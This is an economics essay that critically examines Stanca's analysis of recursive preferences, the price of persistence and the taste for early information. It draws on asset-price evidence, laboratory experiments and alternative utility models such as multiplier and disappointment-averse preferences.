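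### What does the price of persistence measure?

Stanca calculates what share of consumption the same investor would give up to make growth independent from month to month. He sets κ to zero and leaves the other parameters unchanged. With an EIS of 1 and a trend that starts at zero, the investor would give up about 30 percent at a risk aversion of 7.5 and about 40 percent at 10.

He calls this a persistence premium, like the one for two periods. But the two-period premium compares lotteries with the same odds in each period, and setting κ to zero changes the odds. The logarithm of consumption fifty years ahead has a standard deviation of 0.42 with the trend and 0.19 without it. Independent growth also doesn't make consumption itself independent over time. Each month's growth permanently shifts the level of consumption, so high consumption in one year still makes high consumption more likely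 for decades.

Stanca does not report how the premium splits into two parts, but the split can be calculated from formulas that Epstein and colleagues derived. The table is a new calculation from those formulas at a risk aversion of 7.5. It shows how much risk lowers the logarithm of utility, with differences taken before rounding.

| Source of the cost | Slow trend | Independent growth | Difference |
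|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, if all of it resolves next month | 0.230 | 0.049 | 0.181 |
| Extra cost of gradual resolution | 0.230 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Total | 0.460 | 0.099 | 0.361 |

The total difference of 0.361 corresponds to the premium of 30 percent. About half of it, 0.181, remains when the investor learns everything next month under both processes. This half reflects the wider spread of lifetime consumption, not the timing of news, and would by itself produce a premium of 16.5 percent. The other half, 0.180, arises because waiting for news is worse for the investor when there is more risk.

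This calculation therefore does not show information as a benefit of persistence. In the two-period lotteries, persistence gave earlier news about a second-period risk of fixed size. Here the trend adds risk, and the investor learns about most of it only gradually. Knowing the current trend helps them predict growth, but only the variation in growth that the trend itself adds.

Stanca checks whether his result depends on the change in variance. He raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0.780 to 0.797 percent, so that monthly growth has the same variance in both cases, and the premium stays at 30 percent. But this adjustment does little to equalise the risk to consumption decades later, where the two processes differ most.

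A closer counterpart to the two-period premium would keep the distribution of consumption the same at every date. Suppose growth is independent from month to month, but its variance rises over time so that log consumption has the same mean and variance at each date as with the trend. Extending the same formulas to this case gives a total cost of 0.476, compared with 0.460 for the trend. The investor would give up about 1.7 percent of consumption to keep the trend.

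This comparison shows both forces. If all risk resolves next month, the trend is worse than independent growth by 0.014, because it makes consumption more correlated across dates. But when risk resolves gradually, the trend brings news forward, which is worth 0.031. The result does not contradict Stanca's theorem, which starts from consumption that is independent across periods. But it means that the 30 percent is what the investor would give up for lower long-run risk, and is a very poor measure of how much the investor dislikes persistence as such.

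### Evidence from share and option prices

If market prices revealed how much investors value early news, we could rely less on introspection. Scheduled economic announcements seem a natural place to look, because they carry news about future growth while current consumption stays the same. In *Risk Preferences and the Macroeconomic Announcement Premium*, Ai and Bansal (2018) studied American share returns from 1961 to 2014 around events such as employment reports and interest-rate decisions. Shares outperformed safe assets by 6.19 percentage points a year, and 3.36 of those points, or 55 percent of the equity premium, came from the about thirty days a year with major announcements.

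Discounted expected utility implies no premium for holding shares through an announcement, so the observed premium is strong evidence against it, but not evidence of a taste for early news. Ai and Bansal prove that the announcement premium is non-negative for all assets whose payoffs rise with future utility if and only if people dislike risk to future utility, which under recursive preferences means that φ is concave. Multiplier preferences at β = 1 would produce an announcement premium, even though a person with these preferences does not care when risk resolves. Announcement returns therefore support the motive to hedge more directly than they support the taste for early knowledge.

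In *Implied Volatility Duration* (2021), Schlag, Thimme and Weber used option prices to estimate when the uncertainty about each company's shares would resolve. Shares with late resolution earned over 5 percent a year more than shares with early resolution. In their model, this can happen only if investors prefer early resolution. *Risk Adjustment and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* also uses option prices and finds that a preference for early resolution is important in producing large risk premiums.

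Ai and colleagues object that work of the first kind assumes a particular form of utility and cannot distinguish a taste for early news from a dislike of risk to future utility. The objection is especially strong for Epstein–Zin preferences with an EIS above 1, where the two attitudes always occur together, so a return that compensates investors for one will look like evidence of the other.

In *Identifying Preference for Early Resolution from Asset Prices* (June 2026), Ai, Bansal and colleagues try to separate the two attitudes with a newer test. It uses the period before an announcement when investors learn how informative the announcement will be. Someone who likes early news is better off on learning that the announcement will reveal a lot, and worse off on learning that it will reveal little. The paper proves that the risk premium on suitable assets during this period shows whether investors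 prefer early or late resolution.

The volatility implied by options on the S&P 500 share index before interest-rate announcements by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supports a preference for early resolution. This is the best market evidence so far on whether investors prefer early or late resolution, but it does not establish the size of the premium, which could be 2 percent or 30 percent.

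### Taxing inherited advantage

Persistence also matters when advantages pass from parents to children. Stanca studies this in Park's 2009 version of a model by Roland Bénabou (2002). Each family cares about its descendants. A child's human capital, meaning the skills that produce income, depends on the parents' human capital, their spending on education and the child's innate ability. Families cannot insure against low ability.

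The government taxes incomes above a break-even level ỹ and subsidises those below it. A family with market income y has disposable income y^(1−τ)ỹ^τ, where τ measures how progressive the tax is. A family that earns four times the break-even level keeps about 2.5 times that level at τ = 35 percent, and a little less than twice that level at τ = 52 percent. More progressive taxes narrow the gaps between families but weaken the incentive to work and to invest in education.

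Stanca compares the rates that maximise long-run average welfare. In the last column, each child's ability depends partly on the parents' ability, with a correlation of 0.6.

| Preferences | Ability not inherited | Ability inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, risk aversion 1 | 33% | 35% |
| Epstein–Zin, risk aversion 10 | 45% | 52% |

He concludes that persistent ability hardly affects the best tax under standard preferences but raises it substantially when people dislike persistence. But most of the gap between the rows exists even when ability is not inherited. One reason is that human capital still passes from parent to child through the home and education. Another is that the investor in the second row is ten times as risk averse and would want more insurance against any risk.

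The comparison across the rows also mixes two sources. The 33 and 35 percent figures are Park's, while Stanca calculated the other two from a welfare formula with his own parameters. With risk aversion set to 1, that formula gives about 36 percent without inherited ability and 42 percent with it. At a risk aversion of 10, it reproduces Stanca's rates to within 0.2 percentage points. When all four rates come from the same formula, inherited ability raises the best tax rate by about 6 percentage points under both kinds of preferences.

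Inherited ability also increases inequality in this model, much as the trend increased long-run risk. The random part of each child's ability has the same variance in both columns, so a correlation of 0.6 raises the variance of ability across families by 56 percent. Persistence enters the welfare formula only through this variance, so the formula gives the same optimal tax for a society where ability is just as unequal but not inherited.

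The higher tax increases social mobility slightly. Stanca measures how strongly a family's human capital depends on that of earlier generations, and this measure falls from 0.788 to 0.775 when τ rises from 35 to 52 percent. His calculation uses the discount factor where the model's equations require the effect of education spending on human capital. Correcting this changes the fall to one from 0.805 to 0.788.

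## What do experiments show about the two tastes?

In a laboratory, economists can change the correlation between two payments without changing when people learn about them, or tell people earlier without changing the payments. They can rarely make either comparison with market data. The drawback is that most experiments use small sums of money paid a few weeks apart.

### Direct choices between correlated payments

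In *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (2016), Andersen, Harrison and colleagues gave a representative sample of Danish adults 40 choices between two lotteries. Lottery A pays a large amount on one date and a small amount on the other, with a chance p that the large amount comes first. Lottery B pays the large amount on both dates with the same chance p, and otherwise pays the small amount on both. The payment dates were between two weeks and a year apart, and p rose from 10 to 100 percent.

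If we ignore impatience, someone indifferent to correlation would switch from A to B when p reaches 50 percent. With φ = log, u(c) = c, β = 1 and payments of 2 and 1, a person would switch at 58.5 percent. The first payment reveals the second in both lotteries, so the design holds information fixed and measures intertemporal hedging. After separately measuring attitudes to risk and delay, Andersen and colleagues found that the Danes were averse to correlation, which contradicts discounted expected utility.

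In a 2019 experiment, Sebastian Ebert and Gijs van de Kuilen also offered subjects direct choices between positively and negatively correlated payments. According to Rohde and Yu, the subjects chose the negative correlation 1.92 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.5 expected from random choice.

Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2024) let subjects spend a budget on assets that each paid out in one state on one date. A subject could hedge by buying an early payment in one state and a late payment in the other. A single draw of the state settled both dates, so these choices mainly reflect attitudes to correlation between early and late payments. Many subjects violated correlation neutrality, and the evidence for correlation aversion was strong.

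Another group of experiments began with a 2012 study in which James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger asked people to divide money between an earlier and a later payment. Under discounted expected utility, giving both payments the same chance of failing should not change the division, because it reduces the expected utility of each by the same proportion. Yet people spread their money more evenly when the payments were risky.

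In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, Cheung (2015) found that this effect halved when one lottery decided both payments, so that splitting the money between them no longer provided a hedge. The effect disappeared when subjects chose from a price list instead of dividing a budget. Using one lottery instead of two isolates hedging only if subjects learn both outcomes at the same time in each version. Otherwise, it also changes how much the first payment reveals about the second.

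Epper and Fehr-Duda (2015) showed in a comment that people may spread their money because they give distorted weights to probabilities, even if φ is a straight line. In a third comment, Miao and Zhong (2015) found that choices under several kinds of risk supported separating risk attitudes from the willingness to shift consumption over time. In the Epstein–Zin model, that separation produces both the taste for hedging and the taste for early news, so their evidence doesn't distinguish between the two.

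All these experiments pay money, which people can save. If two payments are each €10 or €5, someone who saves freely cares mostly about the total. Positive correlation makes the total €20 or €10, while negative correlation makes it €15 for certain. A person with discounted expected utility who dislikes risk would therefore prefer negative correlation too. Saving becomes a less plausible explanation as the payments move further apart, because people would have to save the money for longer.

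### Pricing each lottery on its own

Rohde and Yu asked 256 students in Rotterdam what sure amount today was worth as much as a lottery that paid €5 or €10, with even odds, on each of two dates. The two payments had positive, negative or no correlation, but they did not ask the students to compare correlations. Each student filled in 21 lists of choices, one choice counted for real, and average earnings were €18.80.

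The table shows the mean effects as a share of the value of independent payments. The last column compares negative with positive correlation directly.

| Payment dates | Dislike of positive correlation | Liking for negative correlation | Negative over positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today and in 4 weeks | −0.7% | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| In 1 and 5 weeks | −2.1% | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| In 1 and 24 weeks | 0.8% | 7.1% | 8.0% |

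The evidence for hedging in the last column is strong. The first column is closer to Stanca's definition of correlation aversion, which starts from independent risks, but the evidence there is weak. Two of the three means have the wrong sign. Rank-based tests, which give less weight to extreme answers, indicate a dislike of positive correlation in the first and last rows but not the middle one.

Subjects also differed widely. Depending on the dates, 31 to 38 percent disliked positive correlation, 40 to 43 percent were neutral and 21 to 27 percent liked it. But the method could not detect small effects. Each list had 20 rows running from €1 to €20, so a typical step was about €1, or 7 to 10 percent of the average answer. A subject with a true effect of 2 percent would usually switch in the same row for both lotteries and appear neutral.

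This coarseness also makes another of Rohde and Yu's findings harder to interpret. Expected utility over whole payment sequences implies that anyone who dislikes positive correlation also likes negative correlation. Yet the two attitudes differed for 58 to 68 percent of subjects. Part of this may be error, since both measures use the same answer about independent payments. A subject who overstates that answer by one row will seem to dislike positive correlation more and to like negative correlation less. Across subjects, the two measures were indeed negatively related, with rank correlations between −0.34 and −0.44.

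### Did the date of the news matter?

Half of Rohde and Yu's subjects learned the outcome of every lottery at the end of the session, so for them the lotteries differed only in correlation. The other half learned each outcome when the money arrived. If the payments were correlated, these subjects could infer the second payment from the first, but if the payments were independent, they had to wait for the second to learn its amount. Their choices could therefore reflect a motive to hedge, a taste for early knowledge, or both.

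Comparing the two groups tests the link between the two tastes. For small risks, Epstein–Zin preferences imply that early news makes up for half of the lost hedging, so the dislike of positive correlation should be about twice as large in the group that learned everything at once. With multiplier preferences and β close to 1, the dislike should be about the same in both groups.

The liking for negative correlation provides a second test. Negatively correlated payments offer both a hedge and earlier news to the group that waits. Under Epstein–Zin preferences, that group should like negative correlation about three times as much as it dislikes positive correlation, while the two effects should be about equal in the other group. The table shows a much larger effect for negative correlation, but a taste for early news can explain this only if the difference between the two effects is larger in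 the group that waits.

Rohde and Yu found no significant difference between the groups in any measure of correlation aversion. Stanca concludes that correlation aversion "does not depend on preference for information". That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment varied the date of the news but did not measure how much each subject valued getting it early. The result fits multiplier preferences better than Epstein–Zin preferences, but it is only weak evidence against Epstein–Zin preferences.

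For example, an investor with an EIS of 1.5 and a risk aversion of 10 who treats the two payments as their only consumption would have a dislike of positive correlation of 6.7 percent with immediate news and 3.4 percent with gradual news. The difference is less than half a row in the choice lists, and each group had only about 125 subjects. With the same EIS, the difference would be at most about 4 percentage points at any level of risk aversion.

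A defender of Epstein–Zin preferences could also say that subjects add the payments to their lifetime consumption. Getting the news four weeks earlier would then remove only about 0.2 percent of the cost of a risk, so the groups should hardly differ. But correlation between payments of a few euros should then hardly matter either. Subjects who pay 5 to 8 percent for negative correlation seem to treat the payments largely in isolation.

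### Paying for early news about consumption

Early news about money can help people plan, so wanting it may not reflect the taste in recursive preferences. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, replaced money with something subjects consumed in the laboratory. They asked 61 people, mostly students in Berlin, to return for two 90-minute sessions, one and five weeks later. Subjects spent part of each session watching YouTube and part moving sliders on a screen, a task chosen to be dull. Their pay did not depend on their choices.

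A coin toss decided whether subjects could watch 85 minutes of YouTube in the final session or only 5. They could have the coin tossed at once or at the start of that session. The early toss came with 50 minutes of YouTube in the middle session, while the late toss came with an amount that varied from 15 to 85 minutes across a series of choices. The amount at which subjects switched between the two gave their timing premium. Because the middle session's amount did not depend on the coin, the premium reflected only their preference about when to learn the outcome, not a taste for correlation between sessions.

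Subjects gave up an average of 4.5 percent of their expected YouTube time to know early. The median premium was zero, 59 percent of subjects had a premium below 2 percent, and 15 percent had one above 10 percent. Nobody strongly preferred to wait. Meissner and Pfeiffer treat these figures as an upper bound, because knowing one's viewing time might still have some practical use. The published version, *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (2022), reports a mean of about 5 percent, and Kubler and colleagues put the share of indifferent subjects at roughly 40 percent.

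Meissner and Pfeiffer contrast their average premium with the premiums of over 20 percent in models of financial markets. The comparison is misleading because their participants faced one coin toss five weeks away, not a lifetime of risk. One can apply the Epstein–Zin formula to the participants' actual choices, treating YouTube time as the only consumption and setting the EIS to 1.5.

| Risk aversion | Predicted timing premium in the experiment |
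|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 10 | 4.2% |

A risk aversion of 10, which produces a premium of 29 percent in the model with a slow trend, predicts almost exactly the average premium observed here. The predicted premium falls at high risk aversion, as the persistence premium did, because both versions are then worth little more than their worst outcome. The average therefore does not rule out the parameters used in finance. The many subjects with a premium near zero are harder to reconcile with those parameters.

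The experiment also tested whether people's other preferences predict their timing premium. Subjects made 42 further choices that revealed their attitudes to risk, delay and uneven consumption. Taken together, these choices yielded an estimate of 0.708 for both α and ρ, which implies indifference to timing. Across individuals, the premium predicted by Epstein–Zin preferences was not significantly related to the premium subjects revealed.

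In the published version, the relation is negative. Errors in estimating three parameters for each person would weaken a true positive relation but would not ordinarily reverse it. The negative relation is the most direct evidence that the taste for early news does not follow from risk aversion and the EIS as the model requires.

### News about money and prizes

Experiments with a single money prize also hold correlation fixed, since there is only one outcome. von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström (2008), in *Risk Preferences in the Small for a Large Population*, studied how a representative sample of 1,422 Dutch people chose between small gambles with real stakes. Their model gave each person parameters for the timing of news, the curvature of utility, loss aversion and the tendency to choose at random. According to Meissner and Pfeiffer, the group's later work found that timing mattered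 least for people's choices.

Whether people prefer earlier or later resolution can depend on how an experimenter describes the risk. Nielsen (2020), in *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, presented uncertainty either as a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries or as a source of information about an outcome. Subjects preferred later resolution under the first description and earlier resolution under the second, and they paid for their preferred timing in both cases. Recursive preferences depend only on the probability tree, so no choice of φ can explain a reversal caused by wording.

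Nielsen also found no dislike of news that arrives gradually. Anyone with a convex W should like full early news at least as much as any gradual version. *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* (2024) reports that, for both gains and losses, most subjects chose to learn an uncertain value gradually but an uncertain probability all at once. In the Kreps–Porteus framework, it should not matter whether the uncertainty is about a value or a probability. The paper attributes the difference to people caring about the process of taking in information as well as about what they learn.

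People also care about what kind of news a forecast may bring. Suppose consumption in the last period is equally likely to be 2 or 1. One forecast has a one-in-three chance of revealing that consumption will be 2, and otherwise lowers the chance of 2 to 25 percent. Another has a one-in-three chance of revealing that consumption will be 1, and otherwise raises the chance of 2 to 75 percent. In experiments with prizes, many people prefer forecasts like the first. With φ = log, β = 1 and 1.5 units consumed in between, the two forecasts are worth 2.9361 and 2.9360, so this version of the model implies that people would be nearly indifferent between them.

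### From an effect of 0.8 percent to risk aversion

Stanca uses Rohde and Yu's experiment to argue that finance models assume too much risk aversion. He looks for the risk aversion at which independent payments are worth 0.8 percent more than positively correlated ones, with an EIS of 1.5 and β = 0.998. Under Epstein–Zin preferences, the effect is

1 − [V(correlated)/V(independent)]^(1/ρ),

where ρ = 1/3 and V is the value of the two payments. With α = −0.203, the bracket is 0.9973 and its cube is 0.992. The effect is therefore 0.8 percent, and risk aversion is 1 − α, or about 1.2, as he reports.

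The result depends heavily on which observation is used. Stanca uses the figure of 0.8 percent from subjects who saw each lottery described as a set of payment sequences, and assumes that the payments are four weeks apart. Across all subjects, the mean at that delay is −0.7 percent when the first payment is today. Matching this would require a risk aversion of about 0.2, which implies that people like persistence and prefer later news.

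His calculation also assumes that subjects learn the size of the second payment only when they receive it, which was true of only half of them. For subjects who learned everything at once, an effect of 0.8 percent corresponds to a risk aversion of about 0.9.

Comparing negative with positive correlation is a better basis for the inference, because the effect is larger and the two lotteries are equally informative. Effects of 5.6 to 8.0 percent imply a risk aversion of about 1.6 to 2.0 at the same EIS, which is still far below 10.

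When the EIS is 1, Stanca reports α = −0.0345, or a risk aversion of 1.03. His formula raises the value of independent payments to the power 1.996/α, but the recursion gives β(1 + β)/α, which is 1.994/α. This small error matters because the effect is also small. With the printed exponent, even someone indifferent to correlation would appear to dislike it by 0.4 percent. The correct exponent gives α = −0.067 and a risk aversion of 1.07.

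Stanca then puts his value of α into the growth model with a slow trend, which lowers the price of removing the trend from 30 percent to 0.2 percent. But α means different things in the two calculations. In the experiment, it multiplies the sum of the logarithms of two payments, whereas in the growth model it multiplies a weighted average of log consumption over all future months, in which the current month has a weight of only 1 − β, or 0.002.

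If φ is the same function of total utility in both settings, α must be divided by 0.002. Risk aversion over lifetime wealth is then about 35, and the price of removing the trend is about 84 percent. If the corrected α carries over unchanged, the price is 0.4 percent. The experiment cannot show which figure is right, because both assumptions fit choices over two payments equally well.

An EIS of 1.5 avoids this problem, because Epstein–Zin preferences then treat proportional risks alike at every scale. But the calculation still assumes that subjects consume only the experimental payments. On that assumption, spreading consumption over two dates is so valuable that a sure €7.50 on each date would be worth about €60 today. Rohde and Yu's subjects gave average answers between €10 and €15.

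If we instead assume that a student spends another €800 in each four-week period, the risk to total consumption is tiny, and the small-risk formula requires a risk aversion of about 60 to produce the same 0.8 percent effect. That figure assumes the student's life ends after the second period, and a longer horizon would raise it. A risk aversion near 1 therefore describes how people treat a few euros considered on their own. Applying it to lifetime consumption assumes that they would respond the same way to an equal proportional risk to everything they have.

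## Can a model separate the taste for early knowledge from the dislike of persistence?

Epstein–Zin preferences tie the taste for early news and the dislike of persistence to the same two parameters, the EIS and risk aversion over wealth. To separate the two, economists have changed φ or u, or given up one of the assumptions behind recursive preferences.

### A risk adjustment with one more parameter

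Stanca proposes the risk adjustment

φ(x) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (x/(1 − γ) + b)^γ,

where γ is below 1 and not zero. The formula is easier to understand through the reciprocal of absolute risk aversion, which is a straight line:

1/A(x) = x/(1 − γ) + b.

Economists call this hyperbolic absolute risk aversion. If b = 0, relative risk aversion is constant at 1 − γ, and φ has the Epstein–Zin form. As γ falls without limit with b fixed, 1/A approaches b, and φ approaches the multiplier form with θ = b. The family connects the two standard models, which lie at the upper and lower limits of the taste for early news.

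Relative risk aversion is R(x) = x/(x/(1 − γ) + b), and its slope is b/(x/(1 − γ) + b)². The slope has the same sign as b, so IRRA holds exactly when b is zero or positive. The function log(x − 0.9), under which a risk-averse person preferred persistence, is the limiting case with γ = 0 and b = −0.9.

Raising b alone lowers both ER and A. A fair comparison holds A fixed, so γ has to fall as b rises. The table keeps A at 1/3 at the mean total of 3 for the lotteries with payoffs of 2 and 1. As before, u(c) = c and β = 1.

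| Risk adjustment φ | b | Information gain | Hedging loss | Persistence premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log x | 0 | 0.042 | 0.085 | 1.5% |
| −1/(x + 3) | 1.5 | 0.013 | 0.082 | 2.4% |
| −exp(−x/3) | 3 | 0 | 0.081 | 2.8% |

The hedging loss hardly changes, while the information gain falls to zero. So over two periods, b separates the two tastes, and a modeller can use it to lower the value of early news with almost no change in how much the person wants to hedge.

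### Do the published numbers hold up?

Stanca tests the new φ on Rohde and Yu's payments of €5 or €10 on two dates, with an EIS of 1.5 and β = 0.998. Under Epstein–Zin preferences with a risk aversion over wealth of 10, positively correlated payments are worth 3.4 percent less than independent ones. He reports that the hyperbolic form with γ = −2 and b = 0.72 gives the same reduction with a relative risk aversion of 0.58 instead of 28.

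A direct calculation confirms the Epstein–Zin figure but gives 1.6 percent for the hyperbolic form. At γ = −2, no choice of b raises the effect above about 1.6 percent. The figure of 0.58 is also wrong. Stanca averages R over the range of utility between the two payments but divides by 5, the difference between the payments in euros. Dividing by 1.33, the width of the range in utility, gives an average of 2.2.

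The next table adds two alternatives that do match the 3.4 percent. R and ER are averages over the same range of utility.

| Preferences | Dislike of positive correlation | R | ER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein–Zin, standard calibration | 3.4% | 28 | 2.4 |
| Hyperbolic, γ = −2 and b = 0.72 | 1.6% | 2.2 | 0.16 |
| Multiplier, θ = 3.2 | 3.4% | 1.8 | 0.0006 |
| Epstein–Zin, less risk averse | 3.4% | 8.4 | 0.73 |

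Stanca's general claim still holds, because the multiplier form, a limiting case of his family, produces the same dislike of correlation with much less risk aversion and almost no taste for early news. But the comparison with R = 28 exaggerates the advantage. Under Epstein–Zin preferences, the dislike of correlation first rises with risk aversion and then falls, so the same 3.4 percent also occurs at R = 8.4. That corresponds to a risk aversion over wealth of about 3.5, not 10.

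A bigger difficulty is that the same b cannot fit both the experiment and a lifetime, because b is a fixed amount of utility. If consumption is steady and the monthly β is 0.998, the future is worth 500 times one month's utility. With γ = −2 and b = 0.72, R is then 2.998, so the person behaves almost exactly like someone with Epstein–Zin preferences and R = 3. Making b 500 times larger would restore its influence over a lifetime, but R would then be about 0.02 for the two payments considered alone.

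Even a b chosen for the long horizon would not solve high timing premiums. With steady consumption and an infinite horizon, ER equals (1 − β)A(x) for every φ. For small risks, a modeller can therefore reduce the value of early news only by reducing absolute risk aversion, which also weakens the motive to hedge.

### The case for multiplier preferences

Multiplier preferences nearly remove the taste for early knowledge when the delay is short and β is close to 1, but not when the delay is long. In the long-run risk model, the investor with an EIS of 1 has these preferences and would still give up 20 to 27 percent of consumption for early news, because some of that news would otherwise arrive decades later.

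Monotonicity, a principle that Antoine Bommier, Asen Kochov and François Le Grand studied in 2017, provides a separate argument for these preferences. It requires that a person never choose a plan if another leads to a better consumption path in every state of the world. Epstein–Zin preferences can violate this principle.

Suppose that in plan X a person consumes 1.5 and then either 2 or 1, depending on whether a coin lands heads or tails. In plan Y they consume 0.5 and then either 2.99 or 1.99, depending on the same toss at the same time. Let u(c) = c and β = 1, so that without risk only the total matters. Plan X gives a larger total either way, 3.5 instead of 3.49 after heads and 2.5 instead of 2.49 after tails. But with φ = log, X is worth 2.914 and Y is worth 2.939, so the person chooses Y.

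Plan Y is attractive because it moves consumption to the date of the toss, where it makes the risk easier to bear. Early news similarly appeals to this person because they face the risk together with more consumption. Under multiplier preferences, extra consumption does not change how much a risk of fixed size lowers a plan's value, so X is worth 0.01 more than Y.

According to Stanca, multiplier preferences are the only Kreps–Porteus preferences that combine monotonicity with a preference for early resolution and a strong form of correlation aversion. However, they limit the choice of parameters in applied work. If u(c) = c^ρ/ρ with a positive ρ, people become more averse to proportional risks as the economy grows. If u is the logarithm, that aversion stays constant, but the EIS has to be 1. Multiplier preferences therefore can't match Bansal and Yaron's calibration, which combines an EIS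 of 1.5 with constant risk aversion.

### Changing u instead of φ

Andreasen and Jørgensen (2020), in *The Importance of Timing Attitudes in Consumption-Based Asset Pricing Models*, keep the Epstein–Zin form of φ and change u, so that the EIS, risk aversion and the attitude to timing can vary separately. An earlier paper, Andreasen and Jørgensen (2016), in *Explaining Asset Prices with Low Risk Aversion and Low Intertemporal Substitution*, uses a different u but gives a formula that shows how this approach works. In a steady state,

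risk aversion = 1/EIS + R × (percentage rise in u when consumption rises by 1 percent).

With the usual u(c) = c^ρ/ρ, the last factor equals ρ, which the EIS already determines. At an EIS of 1.5, the factor is 1/3, so a risk aversion of 10 requires R = 28. If another u has the same EIS but a factor of 1/6, a risk aversion of only 5 gives R = 26.

In the 2016 paper, utility depends on consumption relative to the economy's trend and on public infrastructure that grows with the trend. A shock to the trend therefore affects utility through a separate parameter that appears in neither the EIS nor the formula for risk aversion. People can tolerate ordinary gambles over consumption fairly well and still strongly dislike bad news about long-run growth. With this utility function, the long-run risk model matches asset prices at a risk aversion of 9.8 and an EIS of 0.11.

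With the 2020 version, a standard business-cycle model can match the returns on shares and bonds with a risk aversion of only 5. The 2020 version also corrects two faults of the long-run risk model, in which consumption growth is too closely correlated with share valuations and with the safe interest rate. But Andreasen and Jørgensen attribute the success of Epstein–Zin preferences in these models to a strong timing attitude, not to the separation of the EIS from risk aversion. Their approach therefore does not answer the complaint that people would pay too much for early news.

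Changing u also cannot separate the taste for early knowledge from the dislike of persistence. Under the Epstein–Zin φ, early news makes up for half of the lost hedging when risks are small, whatever u is. A modeller can change u to lower measured risk aversion while keeping both tastes strong, but the ratio between them stays fixed.

### Giving up consistent plans

Kubler and colleagues favour dynamic ordinal certainty equivalent preferences, an older model that Selden and Stux proposed in 1978. In this model, a person replaces the risky consumption at each date with its certainty equivalent and adds up the discounted utilities of these sure amounts. Separate functions represent attitudes to risk and to time, and the total does not depend on when the person learns what consumption will be.

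The drawback is that plans may be inconsistent. Suppose the person evaluates risk with logarithmic utility and adds up the certainty equivalents for each period without discounting. They can have 2 in each of two periods for certain, or let a coin toss decide whether they get 3 and then 1.1, or 1.1 and then 3. Before the toss, the risky plan has a certainty equivalent of 1.82 in each period, for a total of 3.63, so they choose the sure plan, which totals 4. But whichever way the coin lands, they would then prefer the risky plan, which gives a total of 4.1.

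Kubler and colleagues find conditions under which this conflict does not arise. With constant relative risk aversion and a constant EIS, plans stay consistent if the certainty equivalent of the person's portfolio return at each date does not depend on past events. The person then demands the same assets as an investor with Epstein–Zin preferences and the same parameters. If consumption growth is also independent over time, the two models imply the same asset prices, although only the Epstein–Zin investor would pay for early news.

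When the condition fails, the welfare loss may be small. Kubler and colleagues estimate that, with a risk aversion of 10 and asset returns calibrated to data, inconsistency lowers welfare by about 1 percent at an EIS between 0.5 and 0.75, and by about 4 percent at an EIS of 1.5.

However, the model cannot explain a dislike of persistence, because it removes the motive to hedge along with the taste for early news. The certainty equivalent at each date depends only on the odds at that date, so correlation between dates has no effect on value. The person is therefore indifferent between gambles A and B, just as under discounted expected utility.

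*Horizon-Dependent Risk Aversion and the Timing and Pricing of Uncertainty* (Andries, Eisenbach and Schmalz, 2014) keeps more of the Epstein–Zin model. It assumes that people are more averse to risks that will resolve soon than to distant ones, as some experiments suggest. Learning everything early is then less attractive, because it turns distant risks into immediate ones.

The earlier example, in which a person consumes 1.5 and then 2 or 1, shows the effect. If relative risk aversion is 2 at every horizon, early news raises the gamble's value from 2.833 to 2.917. If risk aversion is 2 for a toss next period but 1 for a toss the period after, early news raises the value only from 2.914 to 2.917.

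Andries and colleagues report that a 2012 calibration of the long-run risk model implies a timing premium of 85 percent of wealth. Their own calibration matches the equity premium with a timing premium close to zero. In it, changes in expected growth affect prices as in the standard model, but changes in volatility affect them less. This calibration comes closest to separating the taste for early knowledge from the dislike of persistence, because investors still demand compensation for persistent growth risk but would pay little for early news.

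Here too, people change their minds as the risk approaches. In the example, the toss is worth 1.414 when it is two periods away and 1.333 when it is one period away, so a person offered a sure 1.38 in its place would refuse at first and accept one period later. Andries and colleagues assume that investors foresee such reversals but cannot commit themselves in advance. Choices between sure payments at different dates remain consistent.

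### Disappointment and the fear of news

Other models change how people evaluate the risk itself. Under disappointment aversion, which Faruk Gul introduced in 1991, a person gives extra weight to outcomes below the certainty equivalent. Andries and colleagues point out that recursive versions of this model fit several features of asset prices but still imply an excessive taste for early resolution. A small calculation shows that disappointment aversion can strengthen that taste.

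With an extra weight of 41 percent, a toss between 2 and 1 is worth 1.414, the same as under φ = log. Two independent tosses, with β = 1, are worth 2.828 if the person learns the results one at a time and 2.906 if both at once. The timing premium is 2.7 percent, compared with 1.4 percent under the logarithm. The persistent lottery is also worth 2.828, so the gain from information exactly offsets the lost hedging. This person dislikes risk but is indifferent between independent and fully persistent consumption.

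A disappointment-averse person is worse off learning piece by piece because every piece of news is another chance to be disappointed. Suppose the person consumes 1.5 and then either 2 or 1, and can first hear a forecast that is right three times in four. The forecast raises the gamble's value from 2.914 to 2.925 under the logarithm, but lowers it from 2.914 to 2.893 under disappointment aversion. A disappointment-averse person may pay to hear everything at once and also to avoid a forecast.

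Andries and Haddad (2017), in *Information Aversion*, use a fear of receiving flows of news to explain how households watch their savings. Investors in their model check their portfolios infrequently, especially if they are more risk averse or if share prices are low or volatile. They also benefit from alerts that arrive only after sharp falls.

Andries and colleagues cite investors' inattention to their wealth as evidence that people do not strongly prefer early resolution, which would count against large timing premiums. But a disappointment-averse investor can dislike frequent news, and so be inattentive, while still placing a high value on hearing everything at once, which is what the timing premium measures. Inattention is clearer evidence against recursive preferences with a convex W, under which investors welcome all free information.

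### Caution about the probabilities

The curvature of φ need not represent a taste for or against risk. It may represent doubt about the probabilities. Stanca's Theorem 2 states conditions under which a person with recursive preferences acts as if they distrust their model of the future. Their value is

V = u(c) + β × min over ℓ of {E_ℓ(V next) + I(ℓ‖m)}.

Here m is the distribution of future outcomes in the person's model, ℓ is an alternative distribution, and E_ℓ is the expectation under ℓ. The person looks for the alternative that would hurt most, but the penalty I, which is zero when ℓ = m, keeps them from considering alternatives too far from m.

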